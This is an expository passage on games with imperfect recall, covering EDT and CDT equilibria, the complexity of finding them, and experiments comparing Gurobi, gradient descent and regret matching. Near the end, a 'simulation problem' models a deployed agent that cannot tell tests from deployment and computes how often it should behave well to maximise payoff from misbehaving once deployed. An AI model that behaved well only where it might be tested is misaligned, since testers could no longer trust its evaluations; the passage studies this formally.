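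Under perfect recall, the EDT-Nash equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. They need not be sequential equilibria, because when we test a player's strategy, we allow mistakes only by that player. In the two-player entry game, we keep the entrant's strategy of staying out fixed while we test the incumbent's. The incumbent never gets to move, so its empty threat can remain part of an equilibrium.

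The corresponding refinement of CDT equilibrium is CDT-Nash, from Lambert and colleagues. It divides the causal gain from a change by the expected number of visits to the information set. Without absentmindedness, the two refinements select the same profiles. With absentmindedness, a CDT-Nash equilibrium always exists, but an EDT-Nash equilibrium may not, because the game may have no EDT equilibrium.

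With imperfect recall, an EDT-Nash equilibrium can still fall short of a Nash equilibrium. The game with nature's move separates the concepts:

| Plan | Utility | Standard sequential | Nash | Halpern and Pass's version | Multiselves sequential | EDT-Nash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after left, continue after right, R | 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Continue after left, stop after right, L | 2.5 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
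| Always stop, plan a coin toss between L and R | 2 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The plan to always stop survives because suitable probabilities of mistakes can make the coin toss at M optimal. If she is 1.5 times as likely to continue by mistake after right as after left, she thinks at M that she is at x3 with probability ⅖ and at x4 with probability ⅗. L and R then both have an expected payoff of 0. Given this coin toss, continuing has an expected payoff of −1.5 after left and 1 after right, so she prefers to stop in both cases.

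The refinement also doesn't ensure that a little more memory helps. Berker and colleagues show that partial recall can add a worse EDT-Nash equilibrium even in a single-player game. In the two-move coordination game, going left twice becomes an EDT equilibrium when the player learns which move she is making but not what she did before. The refinement doesn't remove this equilibrium, because every play visits both information sets, so small mistakes reveal nothing new. If she also remembers her first move, only the plan worth 2 remains.

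## How hard is it to find an EDT equilibrium?

The games so far have been small enough to solve by hand, but realistic ones can have millions of nodes, so it matters how fast computation time grows with the size of the tree. With one player and only a few actions at each information set, a computer can find an approximate EDT equilibrium fairly quickly. This becomes much harder if an absentminded player has many actions to mix. With several players, even deciding whether an EDT equilibrium exists can be very hard.

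Computer scientists usually count a problem as easy if an algorithm can solve it in polynomial time, which means in a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the length of the input. The class of such problems is called P. The input here is the game tree, with payoffs rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the permitted error ε. The difficulty depends heavily on how small ε is. With a moderate error, 1/ε is at most polynomial in the size of the tree, as with an error of 1/1,000 in a game with 1,000 nodes. With a fine error, 1/ε can be exponentially large. An error of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ takes only about 1,000 binary digits to write down, but an algorithm that needs 1/ε steps would have to run for 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, which is too many to finish.

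### Checking a strategy

Checking whether a strategy profile is a CDT equilibrium is easy, because it only requires comparing the causal values of the pure actions at each information set. A computer can calculate all these values in two passes through the tree, one downwards for the probabilities of reaching the nodes and one upwards for the expected payoffs.

Checking an EDT equilibrium requires finding the maximum of a polynomial over all mixtures of actions at an information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* notes that no easy way to do this in general is known. With two actions, the polynomial has a single variable and is manageable. With many actions, finding even one best response can amount to solving a well-known hard problem.

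Suppose an absentminded player has to name one of n people, twice, without knowing whether she has already named someone. She gets 1 if she names two different people who are friends, and 0 otherwise. If she picks uniformly at random from a group of k people who are all friends with each other, she fails only when she names the same person twice, so her expected utility is 1 − 1/k. A 1965 theorem of Theodore Motzkin and Ernst Straus implies that she can't do better than picking this way from the largest such group. She has only one information set, so every EDT equilibrium is optimal, and its utility determines the size of that group.

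Finding that size is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a proof, such as a list of 50 mutual friends, that a computer can check in polynomial time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm unless P = NP.

A CDT equilibrium of the same game is easy to find by starting with one person and adding people who are friends with everyone already in the group, until nobody else can be added. An outsider is friends with at most k − 1 of the group's k members, so naming her on a single visit does no better than naming a member. The group may have only two members and yield ½, even if another group of 100 would yield 0.99.

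In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues used the known hardness of this kind of problem, maximizing a quadratic polynomial over the mixtures of one set of actions. They proved that if the number of actions is unlimited, no algorithm can find an ε-EDT equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the game and 1/ε, unless NP = ZPP. (ZPP contains the questions that a randomized algorithm always answers correctly, in polynomial time on average.)

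### Optimal play is hard even with two actions

Limiting the number of actions doesn't make it easy to find an optimal strategy. Tewolde and colleagues show this with a game based on 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. Each clause lists three conditions and is satisfied if at least one of them holds, as in "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

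In the game, chance draws a clause, and the player gives a truth value for each of its three variables in turn. Each variable has its own information set, so she doesn't know which clause chance drew or what she said about the other variables. She gets 1 if her answers satisfy the clause. A pure strategy is a truth assignment, and its expected utility is the fraction of clauses it satisfies, so she can get an expected utility of 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies every clause. Deciding whether she can reach a given expected utility is NP-hard, even if the answer may be off by a constant below ⅛.

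An EDT equilibrium of this game only requires an assignment that she can't improve by changing one variable. To find one, she can start with any assignment and change a variable whenever that increases the number of satisfied clauses. Each change increases that number by at least one, so she can't make more changes than there are clauses.

### Improving one information set at a time

The same idea, called best-response dynamics, finds an approximate EDT equilibrium in any single-player game. *Imperfect-Recall Games* uses this version:

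1. Start with any strategy, such as the first action at every information set.
2. At each information set, compute a randomized action that comes within ε/2 of the best possible ex ante utility, with her behavior at the other sets fixed.
3. If one of these changes raises her utility by at least ε/2, make it and go back to step 2.
4. If none of them does, stop.

When the process stops, the computed action at each set gains less than ε/2, and the best possible action gains at most ε/2 more, so no EDT deviation can gain more than ε. Each change raises utility by at least ε/2, and utility can't rise by more than 1 in total, so the process stops after at most 2/ε changes, which is 200 if ε = 0.01.

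The running time of step 2 depends on the number of actions. The algorithm narrows down the best achievable utility by binary search, using a general solver for polynomial inequalities at each stage to check whether some mixture reaches the target. It then narrows down the mixture's probabilities in the same way. The solver's running time can be exponential in the number of variables, but there is only one variable per action at the information set in question. If the number of actions per set is bounded, step 2 therefore takes polynomial time, however many information sets the game has.

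The whole process then takes polynomial time if the allowed error is moderate. If the error must be very small, each step is still fast, but there may be exponentially many steps. This puts the problem in a class called PLS, for "polynomial local search". In a PLS problem, one can quickly find a starting solution, calculate its score, and find a better neighboring solution if there is one. The aim is to reach a solution with no better neighbor. Such a solution always exists, but it may take a very long time to reach.

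### The proof from MAX-CUT

Finding an EDT equilibrium with a fine error is also as hard as any problem in PLS, which makes it PLS-complete. This holds even with two actions per information set and at most two visits to each set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* proves this starting from MAX-CUT, where the goal is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that the total weight of the links between them is as large as possible. The local version only requires a division that can't be improved by moving a single point, and finding one is known to be PLS-complete.

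To turn the network into a game, give the player one information set for each point v, and let x_v be her probability of putting v in the first group. Her ex ante utility, before rescaling, is

p(x) = W′ · Σ_v (½ − x_v)² + Σ w(t, v) · [x_t(1 − x_v) + (1 − x_t)x_v].

The second sum runs over the links, and w(t, v) is the weight of the link between t and v. The square bracket is the probability that t and v end up in different groups, so the second sum is the expected weight of the cut. The first sum rewards her for moving each x_v towards 0 or 1. Its coefficient W′ is slightly more than twice the total weight of the links, which is enough to force every x_v close to 0 or 1 in an approximate EDT equilibrium.

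Rounding these probabilities gives a division of the network. Changing one x_v from 0 to 1 is an EDT deviation that moves one point to the other group. The weights are whole numbers, so if moving a point improved the cut, it would improve it by at least 1, which is more than a small enough ε allows. So finding an EDT equilibrium of this game also solves the local version of MAX-CUT.

Take four points a, b, c and d in a ring, with each link of weight 1, so that W′ = 10. If the player puts a and b in one group and c and d in the other, she cuts two links, and her utility is 10 + 2 = 12. Moving any one point still leaves two links cut, so this is an EDT equilibrium. The optimal strategy puts a with c and b with d, which cuts all four links and earns 14.

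She could also toss a fair coin at every information set. Her utility would then be only 2, but its slope would be zero in every direction, so this is a CDT equilibrium. It is trivial to find and gives no information about the network. It isn't an EDT equilibrium, because she would gain by choosing one action with certainty at any single information set. Without the first sum, which depends on absentmindedness, it would also be an EDT equilibrium, and the proof would fail.

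In general, a computer can look for a CDT equilibrium in a single-player game by following the slope of ex ante utility uphill. For a moderate error, this takes polynomial time, with no limit on the number of actions. For a fine error, the problem is complete for the class CLS ("continuous local search"), which contains problems solvable by following a continuous function to a point where small steps no longer help. CLS is contained in PLS, and researchers believe it is strictly smaller. Without absentmindedness, EDT and CDT equilibria coincide, so finding either is in CLS.

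### Deciding whether an equilibrium exists

A game with several absentminded players may have no EDT equilibrium, so the first computational problem is to decide whether one exists. *Imperfect-Recall Games* shows how hard this is by attaching a difficult single-player game to the absentminded penalty shoot-out. The shoot-out has an EDT equilibrium exactly when λ ≥ 3, where λ is the shooter's payoff for kicking left when the keeper jumps left.

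We replace that payoff with the start of a game Γ, in which only the shooter moves and the keeper loses whatever the shooter gains. The shooter's utility in Γ takes the place of λ.

- If some strategy in Γ earns her at least 3, let her plan an optimal one. She kicks left, the keeper jumps right, and neither wants to deviate.
- If no strategy in Γ earns 3, then λ is below 3 whatever she plans to do there, and the shoot-out has no EDT equilibrium.

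An algorithm that decides whether the combined game has an EDT equilibrium therefore also decides whether a single player can earn 3 in Γ. Hugo Gimbert, Soumyajit Paul and B. Srivathsan proved in 2020 that the exact version of this second problem is complete for ∃ℝ, so deciding whether an exact EDT equilibrium exists is ∃ℝ-hard. The class ∃ℝ is at least as hard as NP and contains the problem of deciding whether a given list of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Deciding whether an exact EDT equilibrium exists belongs to the larger class ∃∀ℝ, which contains problems of deciding whether some real numbers satisfy such conditions for every choice of certain others. It has this form because an EDT equilibrium is a profile that withstands every deviation.

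The approximate version of the problem is to distinguish games with an exact EDT equilibrium from games without even an ε-EDT equilibrium. This problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a class of questions about whether some choice works against every possible reply, where both are strings of bits. Σ₂ᵖ contains NP, and researchers believe it is strictly larger.

The proof starts with a logical formula whose variables are divided between two players. The problem is to decide whether the first player can set her variables so that the formula is true however the second player sets his. In the corresponding game, each player has one information set, with one action per variable and a spare action. If the first player has m variables, she sets a variable to "true" by playing its action with probability 1/m and to "false" by playing it with probability 0. The spare action gets the remaining probability. Large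 penalties keep her from choosing probabilities between 0 and 1/m. The second player encodes his variables in the same way, but he can also decline to play, which gives both players a payoff of 0.

If the first player has an assignment that always works, there is an equilibrium in which she uses it and he declines. To rule out equilibria in the other case, the proof gives each player one extra variable and also rewards her when the two variables differ, while he wants them to match. The penalties stop both players from mixing, so one of them always wants to switch, as with the shooter and the keeper.

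Each player in this game has one information set, so the result also applies to Nash equilibrium. But deciding whether a Nash equilibrium exists is just as hard even without absentmindedness. In another construction, the second player can leave with a payoff of 0, or stay and let a coin decide between a hard game and the forgetful shoot-out, which has no Nash equilibrium. The whole game has a Nash equilibrium exactly when the first player can guarantee at least 0 in the hard game, since the second player then has no reason to stay. By contrast, an EDT equilibrium always exists in games without absentmindedness.

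*Imperfect-Recall Games* also gives an algorithm that finds an approximate Nash equilibrium whenever an exact one exists, and a small change makes it work for EDT equilibrium. The algorithm repeatedly halves the set of possible profiles and uses a solver to check which half still contains an equilibrium. If the players have m actions in total and the tree has H nodes, the running time includes a factor of about (m · H)^(m²). This factor is polynomial in H for fixed m, but with ten actions the exponent is 100.

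### Why CDT equilibria are easier

Every game has a CDT equilibrium, so a computer can search for one without first checking that it exists. Finding one is PPAD-complete, whether the allowed error is moderate or fine. PPAD is a class of search problems whose solutions must exist for the same kind of reason that a continuous map from a ball to itself must leave some point unchanged.

Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of an ordinary two-player game, given as a table of payoffs, is PPAD-complete. One can write such a table as a tree in which each player has one information set and nobody forgets anything. The tree's Nash and CDT equilibria are the same, so finding a CDT equilibrium is at least as hard.

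Showing that it is no harder requires an existence proof that a computer can follow efficiently. The proof by Lambert and colleagues isn't suitable, because the number of ways to assign its agents to visits grows factorially, reaching 3,628,800 with ten visits. The direct proof in *Imperfect-Recall Games* avoids this problem and lets people use existing fixed-point software to look for CDT equilibria in games with imperfect recall.

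The table collects the results for games that may have absentmindedness.

| Problem | Nash equilibrium | EDT equilibrium | CDT equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One player** | Can she reach a given utility? | Find one | Find one |
| Exact | ∃ℝ-complete | — | — |
| Fine error | NP-complete | PLS-complete* | CLS-complete |
| Moderate error | NP-complete | P* | P |
| **Several players** | Does one exist? | Does one exist? | Find one |
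| Exact | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | ∃ℝ-hard, in ∃∀ℝ | — |
| Fine or moderate error | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | PPAD-complete |

\* This holds if the number of actions per information set has a fixed limit. A dash means the 2023 and 2024 papers give no classification.

The entries don't all cover the same problem, so they need to be compared with care. For a single player with few actions per information set, an EDT equilibrium is clearly easier to find than a Nash equilibrium, since finding an EDT equilibrium with a moderate error is in P, while finding an optimal strategy is NP-hard. With many actions, both can be hard even with a single information set. *Imperfect-Recall Games* leaves open how the two concepts differ more generally, especially in the difficulty of finding an equilibrium rather than deciding whether one exists.

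### Removing chance doesn't help

Many of these proofs use chance moves, but games without them aren't necessarily easier, because a player who forgets her own actions can generate the randomness herself. For example, a fair coin toss between two games G and G′ can be replaced by an absentminded player who chooses A or B twice. Choosing A then B leads to G, and choosing B then A leads to G′. If she makes the same choice twice, the game ends and everyone gets 0.

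If she plays A with probability p, she reaches G and G′ with probability p(1 − p) each. If we shift the payoffs so that hers are always positive in G and G′, she maximizes p(1 − p) by choosing p = ½. She then reaches each game with probability ¼, compared with ½ for each branch in the original game. This scales down everyone's expected payoffs but doesn't change which strategies are best in G and G′.

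*Imperfect-Recall Games* extends the idea to all chance moves by first combining them into one at the root. The new game needs one extra information set, and the number of visits to it grows only logarithmically with the size of the tree. All the hardness results therefore also hold for games without chance moves.

### Experiments on large problems

Hardness results concern the worst case, and typical games may be easier. The 2026 experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, mostly with algorithms that search for CDT rather than EDT equilibria, covered 61 single-player problems with up to 23 million nodes. The problems are of three kinds:

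- In *simulation problems*, a tester may run an agent several times before deploying it. The agent can't tell a test from the real thing, and the game ends if it misbehaves in a test.
- In *detection problems*, a player looks for suitable people in a network and must forget everyone who turned out to be unsuitable. It is like playing Battleship without remembering one's misses.
- In *random problems*, the researchers generate the tree, the information sets and the payoffs at random.

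A small simulation problem shows why the difference between the two concepts matters here. Suppose the tester runs at most two tests. Before each one, it decides with probability ⅘ to run the test and otherwise deploys the agent. After two passed tests, it always deploys the agent. Once deployed, the agent gets 10 for misbehaving and 1 for behaving well. If it behaves well with probability g each time, its expected payoff is

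U = (5 + 4g + 16g²)(10 − 9g) / 25.

Always misbehaving (g = 0) earns 2 and is a CDT equilibrium, because the slope of U is negative there. But U is highest at g ≈ 0.55, where the agent earns about 2.43. Since the agent has only one information set, this maximum is the only EDT equilibrium. An algorithm that searches for CDT equilibria could stop at either point.

One of the tested algorithms was the commercial solver Gurobi, which looks for the true optimum. Three others were versions of gradient descent, which takes small steps in the direction that increases utility fastest. The remaining four belonged to the *regret matching* family, which researchers had used mainly for two-player zero-sum games such as poker. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have done than the current mixture, by the causal calculation. It then plays the actions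 with positive totals in proportion to those totals. A variant called RM⁺ resets negative totals to zero.

We can run RM⁺ by hand for the driver who earns 0, 4 or 1 on a road with two exits. If she starts by continuing with probability ½, her next probabilities are 1, 0.2, 0.656 and 0.664, and the last is already close to the optimal ⅔. The first steps are very large, but RM⁺, unlike gradient descent, doesn't require anyone to choose a step size.

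Gurobi finished on 17 of the 61 problems. It never finished on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes, or on other problems with more than about 20,000. On a simulation problem with 13,000 nodes, it took over four minutes, while RM⁺ took about one second. When Gurobi ran out of time on larger problems, its best strategy, if it had found one, was often worse than those of the other algorithms.

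| Algorithm | Reached a CDT equilibrium | Matched the best utility found |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 72% | 44% |
| AMSGrad, an adaptive form of gradient descent | 98% | 61% |
| Regret matching | 84% | 70% |
| RM⁺ | 90% | 70% |

An algorithm counted as reaching a CDT equilibrium if it came very close to one, usually within four hours. Tewolde and colleagues conclude that regret matching consistently beats standard methods, often by orders of magnitude. That seems fair for some comparisons with plain gradient descent, but the advantage is often smaller. On the largest simulation problem, with four million nodes, RM⁺ took 7 minutes, AMSGrad 21 and gradient descent 45. AMSGrad reached an equilibrium most reliably, although it used the best of 27 settings for each problem, while regret matching had nothing to tune.

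The faster algorithm doesn't always reach the higher utility. On a detection problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad finished in 23 minutes with a utility of 15.87, while RM⁺ took more than three hours but reached 16.36.

On random problems, the faster algorithms could miss the optimum even when Gurobi found it. In one problem with about 12,000 nodes, Gurobi took almost two hours to find a strategy worth 1.00. Gradient descent reached 0.97 in about three seconds, and RM⁺ reached 0.93 in less than one second.

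Regret matching's large steps can also lead it to a very bad strategy. Suppose an absentminded player chooses left or right four times and gets 16 only for the sequence left, left, right, right. If she goes left with probability x, her utility is 16x²(1 − x)², which peaks at 1 when x = ½. If regret matching starts at x = 0.4, where left is slightly better than right, it jumps to x = 1. Her utility there is 0, and changing one choice can't raise it, so the algorithm stays there. Gradient descent with small steps would have reached ½. "Always left" is a CDT equilibrium but not an EDT equilibrium, and a single round of best-response dynamics would take her from there to the optimum.
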